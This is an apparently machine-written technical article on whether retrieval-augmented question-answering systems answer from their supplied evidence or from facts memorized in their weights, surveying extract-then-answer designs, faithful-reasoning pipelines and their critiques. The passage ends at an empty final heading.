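# When Language Models Answer from Memory Instead of the Evidence They Are Given

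## Evidence pipelines and the two sources of an answer

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from examples in a very large body of text. During training, many facts end up in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can often answer a factual question from the question alone. Many question-answering systems still search an encyclopedia, a company's files or a user's uploads first, and add the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some systems then cut the passages down to the few sentences or facts that bear on the question, and a model answers from that selection.

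In an evidence pipeline, the model that writes the answer can draw on facts stored in its weights as well as the selected evidence, although designers often say that the answer rests only on the evidence. The stored facts can replace what the evidence states or fill in what it lacks, and the user sees no sign of either. Researchers disagree about how serious this is and whether it is always a fault.

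### How a pipeline turns a question into an answer

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector, a long list of numbers, for each chunk. When a question comes in, a retriever computes a vector for it too and fetches the handful of chunks whose vectors match it best. A second model, the generator, reads the question joined to a fetched chunk and writes the answer. Since any of the chunks might be the useful one, the system adds up over them:

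p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is a chunk, and y is a possible answer. The first factor is the retriever's probability for the chunk, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given the question and the chunk. The θ stands for the generator's weights, which Lewis and colleagues call the system's "parametric memory".

Plain RAG, as Tang and Han (2026) describe it in *Select-And-Extract*, drops the sum and gives the model all of the most similar chunks at once. They object that the search may miss the right passage, or the model may misread it because it is long and mostly irrelevant. *Select-And-Extract* therefore adds two steps between the search and the answer. Suppose the question is who the United States fought in World War I. The system fetches ten or twenty candidate chunks and makes a short synopsis of each from its metadata, its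 keywords and a key sentence. A first call to the language model picks the three or five most promising candidates from the synopses. A second call reads those in full and writes out the evidence as a small table, which for a "who" question has columns for the fact, a supporting quotation and the source. One row might state that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. A third call gets only the question and the table, and writes the answer.

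This is an extract-then-answer pipeline. The table is the selection, and the model in the third call is the answerer. The evidence bottleneck is the rule that the source text can reach the answerer only through the selection.

How strictly a system enforces that rule varies. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, train a model to reason about the passages, then extract evidence, then answer. To score the evidence alone, they delete the passages and the reasoning from the input before the model answers. Blocking the model's attention to them would not be enough, they argue, because its internal states could already have absorbed some of what the passages contain. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use the company's model Claude, applies the rule much more loosely.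 The developer puts the whole document in one prompt and asks the model first to copy out relevant quotations and then to base its analysis only on those. The document remains in the input during the second step, so the restriction depends on the model following the instruction.

### Why people want the answer to rest on visible text

The simplest reason to have a model answer from supplied evidence is that people can check the answer against a passage, whereas they can't read a fact off the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that their index consists of raw text, which people can read and rewrite. The Anthropic guide recommends having the model cite a quotation for each claim and withdraw any claim for which it finds none. In *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt tells the model to use only the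 retrieved evidence, avoid outside knowledge and put one factual claim in each sentence. A second model then compares every claim with the saved evidence.

The other practical reason is that documents are easier to update than a model. A model's weights stay fixed after training while facts change, and retraining is expensive (Augenstein, 2025, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). If the answer to "Who is the President of Peru?" comes from a document, an operator can update the answer by changing the document.

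Companies that sell such systems talk mostly about trust. Google described its research assistant, then called NotebookLM, as giving answers grounded in the user's sources, with in-line citations "for accuracy, transparency, and trust". Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). Thomson Reuters, whose legal assistant CoCounsel runs on Claude, told Anthropic that the assistant has to cite its work for practising attorneys to trust it.

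All of this depends on the answer coming from the passage. If it comes from the model's weights, a lawyer who checks the citation isn't checking the basis of the answer, and an operator who corrects the document may still get the old answer. But many designers never meant to exclude memory. Lewis and colleagues wanted to use both sources. Some of their test questions had no answer in Wikipedia, and for those, they wrote, the system could rely on parametric knowledge to give a reasonable response. Extraction steps, too, often have a purpose that has little to do with provenance. Zhao and colleagues want shorter, cleaner input because irrelevant snippets distract the model and slow it down.

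### Parametric and contextual knowledge

The standard terms for the two sources are parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge. Parametric knowledge, or memory, consists of facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights. Contextual knowledge is information in the text that comes with the question. "Knowledge" is a loose word for what happens inside a program that predicts words. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) concede in *DisentQA* that the word may be anthropomorphic, but keep it because it is useful and common.

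Researchers test what a model has in memory by asking it the question without supplying any text. The model's response is called the closed-book answer. A single try can mislead because models tend to agree with whatever a question seems to presuppose. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) therefore counts an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it under several phrasings and also rejects the contrary answer.

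A knowledge conflict occurs when the text supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), uses the term more broadly, to include passages that contradict each other and a model that contradicts itself when someone rephrases the question. The conflict between text and memory is the one that matters for evidence pipelines. Xu and colleagues trace it to two main causes. Either the memory is out of date, or the text contains misinformation, sometimes planted on purpose. The model should follow the text in the first case but not in the second. The same passage may contradict what one model learned and agree with what another learned, so Xu and colleagues advise researchers to select test passages separately for each model.

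Researchers can also create a conflict deliberately. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) did so in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* to test how often models stick to what they learned. They start with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. Software checks that the answer is a name, a date, a number or the like, then replaces every mention of it in the passage with something else, usually of the same type, and leaves the question unchanged. In their best-known example, the question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and the edited passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". A system that answers from the passage should return "Taiwan", but the model returns "Germany".

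"Germany" is true, but it is the wrong answer for an evidence pipeline, which is supposed to answer from the text it is given. The edit is useful because it is absurd. Hardly anything in a model's training could have suggested Taiwan, so that answer would almost have to come from the page. In ordinary use, the memorized answer is often the wrong one. Aharoni and colleagues give the example of asking who the president of the United States is, where the answer in the model's weights may be out of date.

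### The paths into an answer

Information can get into the answer along three paths:

- document → selection → answer
- question → answer
- weights → answer

In the example, "Taiwan" reaches the answerer through the first path. The extractor copies the edited sentence from the document into the selection, where the answerer finds it.

From the question alone, a model can tell that the United States fought somebody in World War I and that the answer should be a country or an alliance. The question is also enough to prompt a model trained on many histories of the war to recall "Germany". A designer could remove this cue by withholding the question from the answerer, though a sentence about the United States declaring war in April 1917 is itself a fairly strong cue.

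"Germany" comes along the third path. A designer cannot simply close that path, because the answerer needs its weights to read at all, and the same weights store the fact about Germany. The edited sentence mentions one country declaring war on another but no fighting, so the answerer needs some knowledge of language and the world to get from it to an answer. Sun and colleagues likewise note that even in tasks that call only for contextual knowledge, reasoning about a passage may indirectly draw on what the model learned in training.

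Tang and Han's notation for the last step of their pipeline puts all of this in one line:

a = θ(q, d)

The answer a depends on the question q, the extracted evidence d and the model θ. The original documents do not appear on the right-hand side because the evidence bottleneck keeps them from the answerer, which controls the first path. If the extractor leaves out the Taiwan sentence, the answerer cannot learn of it from the document. But the bottleneck does not limit which facts θ can supply.

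Memory can also affect the evidence before the model answers. In Tang and Han's system, the same model writes the evidence table and the answer. An extractor that copies sentences word for word can only choose among them, but one that writes its own summary could in principle add "Germany" from memory. The answer would then match the extracted evidence but misreport the document.

### Four ways memory and evidence can meet

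The answerer can treat the two sources in four ways. In each example below, the question is who the United States fought, and the closed-book answer is "Germany".

| Case | What the selection states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contradicts the evidence and wins | The United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 | Germany |
| The evidence is ignored altogether | Taiwan in one run, Brazil in the next, nothing in a third | Germany every time |
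| Memory fills a gap in the evidence | The United States declared war in April 1917 (no enemy named) | Germany |
| Memory and evidence agree | The United States declared war on Germany in 1917 | Germany |

The right-hand column is most of the difficulty: a user who sees only the answer cannot tell which row produced it.

The first case is an override, which differs from the second in whether the passage had any influence. In an override, the passage may well have made the model more likely to answer "Taiwan", but not by enough, and a more convincing passage might have changed the answer. In the second case, the model ignores its evidence and would give the same answer whatever the passage said. Longpre and colleagues have this in mind when they write of models that parrot memorized answers and ignore relevant documents completely. One answer is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so somebody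 has to vary the passage and see whether anything changes. A model can also ignore an accurate passage and still answer correctly, and nobody would notice.

When a model supplements, it fills a gap in the passage from memory without contradicting the passage. An evidence-only system ought to abstain, that is, decline to answer, when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Google lists missing information among the reasons its notebook may not answer a question, and Anthropic's recipe has the model state that it found no relevant quotations. Partial gaps are harder to judge. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text saying that somebody called Z-man was born on earth, and a question about the shape of the planet he was born on. The model can find the planet in the text but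 has to add "spherical" from memory. Most users would want that answer and would be annoyed by a refusal. However, the answer contains a fact that the evidence lacks, and a citation to the sentence about Z-man would make it look fully sourced.

When a model's memory and the evidence agree, the answer doesn't show which one it came from. Aharoni and colleagues regard this uncertainty as a core problem of question answering with generative models, and *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise states that one has no idea which of the two sources contributed more. Citations don't resolve the uncertainty, because they can show only that the text supports the answer, not how the model arrived at it. The checking model in the hybrid retrieval framework, for example, marks a claim as supported if the evidence directly justifies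 its full meaning, so "Germany" passes whether it came from the page or from the model's weights.

Answering from memory does no harm as long as the model's memory and the documents agree. But a pipeline tested only on well-known facts and accurate documents can look entirely faithful to its evidence while hardly using it. The problem shows when someone replaces a document with a newer one in which the relevant fact has changed, and the answer stays the same.

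## The case that the structure confines answers to the selected evidence

A designer who wants answers to change when the document changes can instruct the model to ignore what it remembers, but the model may not comply. The designer can also build the pipeline so that the answerer never receives what it would need to answer from memory. The argument for this design is that a model can recall the answer to a question only if it has the question. If software copies the evidence word for word from the source and gives the answerer only that evidence, without the question, then the answer has to come from the evidence, whatever else the model has stored.

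### Predictors that receive only an extract

The idea began in research on explaining the decisions of programs that classify text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, worked with 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's look, smell and taste. They wanted a system that would predict a rating and show which words it was based on, so they split the job between two modules. A generator picks a few words from the review, called the rationale, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. In one review that gave five stars for look, the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

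Nobody tells the generator which words to pick. The two modules train together to keep this cost low:

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

Here x is the review, y is the true rating, and z is a string of ones and zeros that marks the selected words. The first term is the error of a prediction made from those words. The second is a penalty for each selected word, and the third is a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected text, which favors whole phrases over scattered words. For ratings of a beer's look, 96% of the words the generator selected were in sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the look.

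Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found this joint training unstable and separated the parts. One model scores each word's importance, an extractor keeps the top-scoring words, and a new classifier trains and predicts on those words only. They call the extract a faithful explanation because it "was the only text available to the predictor". The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in some tasks. With 30% of each film review, their classifier scored 0.94 out of 1, against 0.95 for one that read the whole review. With 10% of each medical abstract, it scored 0.68 against 0.73. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025).

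This structure guarantees which part of the document the classifier used, but Jain and colleagues admit that they don't clearly understand how the classifier gets from the extract to its decision. That hardly matters for beer ratings, since a model is unlikely to have memorized what one reviewer thought of one beer's color. It matters much more for a question about the First World War, because the model may already have the answer in its weights.

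### Keeping the question from the answerer

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) applied the split to question answering. Its system works in small steps, each with two calls to a language model. In the selection call, the model gets the question and a list of statements, and selects the statements it needs. In the inference call, it gets the selected statements without the question, and writes a new statement that follows from them. The system adds the new statement to the list and repeats the process. In one puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The system selects those two statements and infers that Emily is afraid of mice. A model is unlikely to reach that answer from what it has read about real wolves.

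When Creswell and colleagues let the model write out its selection freely, it often made up facts. So they had it score every statement in the list instead, and took the one with the highest probability. They argue that the model "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer", because the selection is restricted in this way and the inference call doesn't include the question. On ten sets of logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75% right this way, compared with 41.32% when it wrote out all its reasoning in one go and 2.94% when it answered directly.

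These scores are good evidence that the split helps with logic, but they don't measure where the answers came from. The puzzles also included all the facts needed to solve them. The system ran for a fixed number of steps and returned its last inference as the answer, so it couldn't decline to answer.

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, built a similar system with a stricter final step. One model picks a rule, another picks the facts that the rule needs, and a third gets only that rule and those facts and writes a conclusion. After the last round, ordinary software searches the conclusions for the statement in question or its negation, and returns "Unknown" if it finds neither. No language model takes part in that search, so no remembered fact can enter at that step. The system judged 99.2% of statements correctly, compared with 99.8% for an earlier system that could draw on all the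 rules and facts at once. But a text search can produce the final answer only when the question is whether a given statement is true.

### A definition of faithful reasoning

The fullest version of the argument comes from Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. To prevent silent answers from memory, they build a system whose steps match a textbook definition of valid reasoning, which they set out in four parts:

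- A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
- A *reasoning trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is the set of statements supplied with the question and T is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference from an earlier step.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

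A program can enforce connectedness, because that depends only on where each sentence came from, but it cannot ensure that the inferences a language model writes are logically correct. Creswell and Shanahan therefore claim only that the whole trace is valid if each inference is correct.

### The runway question, step by step

Their main example is a school science question. It asks what would be most effective in reducing air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and offers four options: giving pilots feedback on their performance, giving passengers flight information, adding aircraft, or adding runways. The context consists of three statements:

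1. A runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.
2. Airports have runways for airplanes.
3. As the number of pathways increases, traffic congestion in the area usually decreases.

The selection model gets the question and the context. Creswell and Shanahan trained it to output labels instead of sentences, in the form "sent 0. We know that sent 1". A program then keeps only the labels and replaces each with the statement it refers to. A fact that isn't in the context has no label, so the selection model can't introduce it. Here it picks the first two statements.

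The inference model gets those two statements and writes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The system adds this sentence to the context. In the second round, the selection model picks the new sentence and the third statement, and the inference model writes that as the number of runways at an airport increases, traffic congestion in the area usually decreases.

The inference model never gets the question or the four options. Creswell and Shanahan withhold them to stop it from "cheating", their term for predicting the answer from the question and presenting it as an inference. They had found this in EntailmentWriter, an earlier model that gets the question as a hypothesis to prove. Its final inference often helped answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected.

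A module called the halter turns the fourth statement into an answer in two stages. First, it gets the question and the latest inference, and outputs whether the inference is enough to answer the question. If not, the system does another round of selection and inference. If so, the halter gets a new prompt with the inference and the four options, but not the question, and picks the option that most closely matches the inference. If the system reaches its limit on rounds before the halter outputs "yes", it returns "Unknown".

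This is the basis for the paper's strongest claim, that the model "cannot rely on knowledge embedded in its weights" when it answers. Any large model could probably guess that more runways would ease congestion. But when the halter chooses an answer, it is given only four answer options about airports and one sentence about runways, not the question. It can match the sentence to an option, but it can't recall the answer to a question it hasn't been given. If the context is about another subject, the final inference should match none of the options, and the first stage should return "Unknown" before the halter chooses.

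The training supports the argument too. Creswell and Shanahan trained each module separately on worked examples and never trained the whole pipeline to get final answers right. Training therefore didn't reward the modules for passing answers to one another in hidden ways, as joint training might. If memory did affect an inference, it would have to appear as an English sentence that doesn't follow from the ones before it, which a reader could catch, unlike a fact that a model uses silently. The main objection is that memory can still influence what each module does, even when the connections between modules are sound.

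This structure has some exceptions. For ProofWriter, a collection of artificial logic puzzles, the halter works in one stage and receives the question along with the inference. Creswell and Shanahan defend this by noting that every statement in the collection appears in both its original and negated forms, so a model that used only the question would be right half the time. The most accurate version of the system also has a value function, which receives the question and the context and scores partial traces so that the system can pursue several and keep the best. The value function can't add anything to a trace, but it gives the question more influence over which trace is chosen.

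### Taking the evidence away

If a system's structure makes its answer depend on the context, the system should fail when given the wrong context. Creswell and Shanahan tested this on questions derived from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science problems with worked proofs, by giving each question the context of a different problem. On ProofWriter, they kept the necessary rules but removed the facts. They compared their system with two others, and all three used 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Proof + Answer writes a whole proof and then the answer, with everything in its input. EntailmentWriter was trained to add an answer after its proof.

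| System | EntailmentBank, right context | EntailmentBank, random context | ProofWriter, complete context | ProofWriter, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Both rival systems kept nearly half of their EntailmentBank score when the context was irrelevant to the question. The selection-inference system kept about 13% (9.4 out of 72.4), although the paper reports less than 12.5%. On ProofWriter, the rival systems hardly relied on the facts.

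The EntailmentBank result is strong, but it combines the effect of relying less on memory with the effect of being allowed to decline. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 9.4% almost certainly means the system often returned "Unknown". The other systems had to answer every time, and lucky guesses could account for much of their score. The comparison therefore can't show how much less the system drew on memory than they did. Declining is still the right response for a user when the document is useless.

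With the facts removed, the system returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the ProofWriter problems. It scored 29.5%, so nearly all its answers to the remaining 30.3% were right, even though no valid proof was possible. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because the puzzles are about things like a rough cow that visits a lion. Creswell and Shanahan note that the rules in this dataset may themselves leak information. Under one rule, for example, the lion is nice if the cow visits it and something else visits the cow, and the question is whether the lion is nice. An inference model that ignored the condition would correctly conclude that it is. If that is what happened, the answers did come from the selected text, but through invalid reasoning.

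The structure succeeds most clearly at preventing invented facts. On the version of the science questions that adds irrelevant statements to the context, Proof + Answer made up facts in 60% of problems. The selection-inference system made up facts in none of them, because it selects statements by label. Without the irrelevant statements, it made up facts in 1% of problems, probably because the selection model had garbled its labels. EntailmentWriter, which was also designed to refer to statements in the context, made up facts in at most 3% of problems.

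A more recent test shows how unusual a fall from 72.4% to 9.4% is. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested a medical question-answering agent by replacing its retrieved evidence with irrelevant text. A version trained only to get final answers right dropped from 74.56% to 69.38%, so it had hardly been using what it retrieved. The full version, whose training also rewarded faithfulness to the evidence, dropped from 75.12% to 58.50%. The larger drop is an improvement because it shows that the full version relied more on the evidence, but it still kept more than three quarters of its score without relevant evidence.

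Creswell and Shanahan state two limits on their claim. First, they can't guarantee that each inference follows from its selection. On ProofWriter, the inference model was almost always right when given a correct selection. On the science questions, only 64% of its inferences matched the reference by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, though an inference can differ from the reference and still be true. Second, they assume that the supplied context is sufficient to answer the question, which they concede is unlikely in most real settings.

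The size of the models is a further limit. A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Creswell and colleagues found a hint that size matters. When they had plain models choose among listed answers to their logic puzzles, one with 280 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion. They suggested that the larger model might have stronger prior beliefs and favor them over the stated facts, but left this question for further study.

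### Newer systems with similar guarantees

Many current pipelines state the evidence-only rule in a prompt. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) instructs the model to answer only from the evidence and to avoid "external information, parametric knowledge, or opinions". In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the final prompt resembles the halter's: the model must match answers to sub-questions with the listed options and use nothing else. But that prompt also includes the original question, so the model could still answer from memory if it didn't follow the instruction. The structural argument is meant to hold even in that case.

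Some designers have made the selection step stricter instead. A model that writes its quotations freely can imitate the format of a citation and invent the content. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that switches into a separate extraction mode whenever the model writes an opening bracket, so that the quoted words come from the source. Other systems, such as the one in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), return only passages from the documents, with no written answer.

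The recent work closest to *Faithful Reasoning* is *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), which describes a system for answering questions that require several documents. An agent reads paragraphs one at a time and keeps notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs. Software copies every sentence the agent reads into a store, and the model can cite the entries but can't create or change them. When the reading ends, a new call to the same model receives the question and the store but not the notes. Diehl and Lim write that the agent's earlier reasoning "shapes the final answer only through which paragraphs it selected to read".

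In their example, the question is who the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, was. The agent had read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it still proposed the wrong person. The fresh call, given the same sentences but none of the notes, answered Mary. Across 1,000 questions for which the agent had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, the fresh call also beat the agent's own proposals on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 21.20 points with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and by 6.88 with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

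This is good evidence that a boundary can keep faulty reasoning out of an answer, but weaker evidence that it can keep out memory. The question crosses the boundary along with the evidence, and a model may well have learned facts from Wikipedia in training. Diehl and Lim also count all correct answers together, whether or not the agent had read every paragraph it needed, so their breakdown does not show how many of those answers the model completed from memory.

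*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim, for questions about tables of data. Its system translates a claim, such as one about how many more goals Brazil scored than Italy, into a formal statement to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. A proof can use a piece of evidence only if the surrounding program has certified that it came from a tool call, such as a lookup in the table. A number the model remembers has no certificate, so the checker won't accept it as evidence. "Every verified output structurally descends from a tool call", and the system abstains when the checker rejects a proof. The system got all 120 unambiguous test claims right, while the same model with the same tools but no proof checker got 114.

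Here the guarantee no longer depends on a language model's inferences, a dependence that Creswell and Shanahan could not remove. But both the evidence and the question have to fit a formal language, and a spreadsheet of football scores fits one much better than a contract or a history of the war does. The checker also can't verify that the formal goal matches what the user had in mind.

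## The case that the weights remain a second source

Most pipelines have no proof checker to reject a number that the model remembers. The answerer's weights take part in producing every answer, so designers who control which text reaches the answerer can't conclude, as they do, that the answer rests on that text. Longpre and colleagues wrote that the text and the weights have an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour", and limiting the text doesn't make that division clearer.

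### Two claims that sound alike

An extract-then-answer pipeline consists of two functions:

S = g(Q, D; φ)

A = f(Q, S; θ)

Q is the question, D the document, S the selection and A the answer. The selector's weights are φ and the answerer's are θ, though many systems use one model for both.

The evidence bottleneck supports the claim that, for a given question Q, the text of the document D affects the answer A only through the selected sentences S. If the selector picked the same sentences from a different document, the answer would be the same, apart from any randomness in the model's choice of words.

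The claim that the answerer reasons only from the selection is about θ. Imagine weights θ′ with the same reading skill but different facts, perhaps from training on histories in which the United States fought Brazil in World War I. The evidence-only claim is that the answer would not change:

f(Q, S; θ) = f(Q, S; θ′)

The text-flow claim can be true when this one is false. Suppose an answerer answers "Germany" to the war question whatever the selection contains. The text-flow claim holds, because the rest of the document has no effect on the answer. But the selection has no effect either, and with weights θ′ the answer would be "Brazil".

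An engineer can confirm the text-flow claim by reading the pipeline's code. Testing the evidence-only claim directly would require changing the facts in the weights and nothing else. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They studied the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which other researchers had tested by editing the written steps and checking whether the answer changed. Tutek and colleagues object that deleting a step from the text leaves the information in the weights, where the model can still retrieve it. They call what text editing measures contextual faithfulness. Measuring parametric faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches what the model draws from its weights, requires changing the weights.

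They therefore retrained the model briefly to make one written step less probable, and asked the question again. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 96% to 98% of the answers to other questions stayed the same, and the score on a broad knowledge test went from 63.9 to 63.8. The retraining preserved the model's general ability but only partly erased the targeted step, whose probability fell by 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of intervention and measures the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer.

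In these experiments a changed answer is the good result, because it shows that the written reasoning reflected something in the weights. In an evidence pipeline, however, the answer should stay the same if someone erases "Germany" from the weights but leaves the sentence about Germany in the selection.

### The answerer recalls the answer

Memory can enter most simply at the last step, when the model answers the question from what it remembers. A citation doesn't rule this out. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of asking a model for the capital of Germany when one of the retrieved documents states that it is Berlin. The model might read the answer there and cite the document, or it might recall "Berlin" and then find a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The output would be the same either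 way. They argue that a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained for RAG, on real search questions. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them without context onto other documents, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. This is good evidence that the model often attaches citations by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the model answers from memory, because the documents originally cited for those phrases were still in the input. The model could have read the answer in one document and cited another.

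### The selector already has an answer

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine classifiers that predict from an extract, including those of Lei and colleagues and Jain and colleagues. They accept that the extract is the predictor's only input. But they object that the selector processes the whole document, so it can predict the label itself and then choose an extract that leads the predictor to the same label. A process that appears to select and then predict can therefore be "predict-select-predict".

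They describe two ways this could happen. In what they call a Trojan explanation, the selection encodes the answer. The selector might highlight words near the beginning of a review if it is positive and near the end if it is negative, and the predictor could learn to read the position and ignore the words. A dominant selector makes the decision itself, then picks words that look reasonable but had little to do with that decision. Their invented example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and the selector has also learned to imitate human highlighters, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. The selector would decide on "negative" because of "Iran" but send the predictor "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the verdict, although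 the predictor never received either word.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real selections carry such codes by training a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from the positions of the selected words alone.

| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues' system | Jain and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50% | 69% | 54% |
| News stories | 25% | 41% | 35% |
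| Medical abstracts | 33% | 33% | 39% |

The positions usually carried some information about the decision. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used that information, only that nothing in the design prevents them from using it. The results also weaken one defense of *Faithful Reasoning*, that its designers trained each module separately, because Jain and colleagues did the same and the positions in their system still carried information.

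In these classifiers, the hidden decision comes from unselected text and from associations learned in training. A question-answering selector may have the entire answer in its weights. It receives the question and, for the science questions in *Faithful Reasoning*, the four answer options. If a document names a former president in one paragraph and the current one in another, a selector that remembers the former president might pick the outdated paragraph. The answerer would then follow its evidence exactly and still give the answer the selector remembered, and a test of the answerer alone would find nothing wrong.

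Memory can also affect the search that comes before selection. Some systems have a model write a supposedly hypothetical passage that answers the question, then look for real documents that resemble it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested two versions of this method with seven models on claims from three fact-checking datasets. For between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims, the passage contained a sentence that followed from the evidence the search was meant to find. On claims about Wikipedia, one version using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found 40.0% of the right evidence in its top five results when the passage contained such a sentence, and 23.4% when it did not. A plain search found 26.8% across all claims. Some of the difference between 40.0% and 23.4% may be due to the claims themselves, since evidence that a model can't recall may be obscure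 and harder to find by any method.

A search biased toward the model's memory doesn't always change the outcome. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral passages to guide the search. The model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it treated as false, and about half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each stance, but the final verdicts were stable.

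### An inference step adds a premise

In pipelines that reason in several steps, a model can introduce a remembered fact between selecting evidence and answering. Creswell and Shanahan's published example traces include two likely cases, both among the traces that their system's value function scored highest.

One question is why fanning makes a wood fire burn hotter. The inference model received the statements that more oxygen makes a fire burn more and that fanning increases the oxygen near the fire. It wrote that fanning increases "the amount of burning woodchips". Neither statement mentions wood, and the model did not have the question, so the woodchips must have come from associations learned in training, though they are at least visible in the trace.

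The other case is harder to notice because the answer is right. The question is which type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, and the context includes the fact that air near the ocean is humid. After three rounds, the last inference was that the air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm, with no mention of moisture. The module that picks the answer received this sentence and four options, including "moist and warm" and "dry and warm", and chose "moist and warm". The sentence is consistent with both, so the model may have made a lucky guess or associated oceans with moisture.

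Suppose someone edited the context to state that ocean air is dry. If the inferences again left out how moist the air is, the last call would receive the same input as before. It would presumably return "moist and warm" again, which would now contradict the evidence.

### How much hiding the question helps

*Faithful Reasoning* argues that a model can't recall the answer to a question it hasn't been given. But a good selection is relevant to the question, so it tends to reveal the topic, as "close to the ocean" does here. The answer options narrow the topic further.

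Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from multiple-choice problems without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. One of the tests was ARC, the original source of the science questions in *Faithful Reasoning*. Balepur and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models had memorized the test items. Some of the success probably came from patterns in the options, such as one option standing out from the rest.

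But the models could also sometimes work out what the question was. The researchers had a Llama 2 model guess the missing question from the options and then answer its own guess. They examined 43 ARC problems where the model chose the right answer and one of the options answered its guessed question. In 42% of them, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models can also answer multiple-choice problems without seeing the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a problem whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for their own tests without questions because these models had scored well when given only the options.

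The last module in *Faithful Reasoning* receives the options and a sentence on the topic, which can aid recall more than the options alone. The system scored poorly when Creswell and Shanahan supplied the context of a different problem, but that change also removed the clue to the topic. For example, a sentence about mountains on the moon does little to help a model recall a fact about runways. Withholding the question probably makes recall less likely, but a better way to measure the effect would be to keep the context on topic and change what it states.

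### What altered evidence can and cannot show

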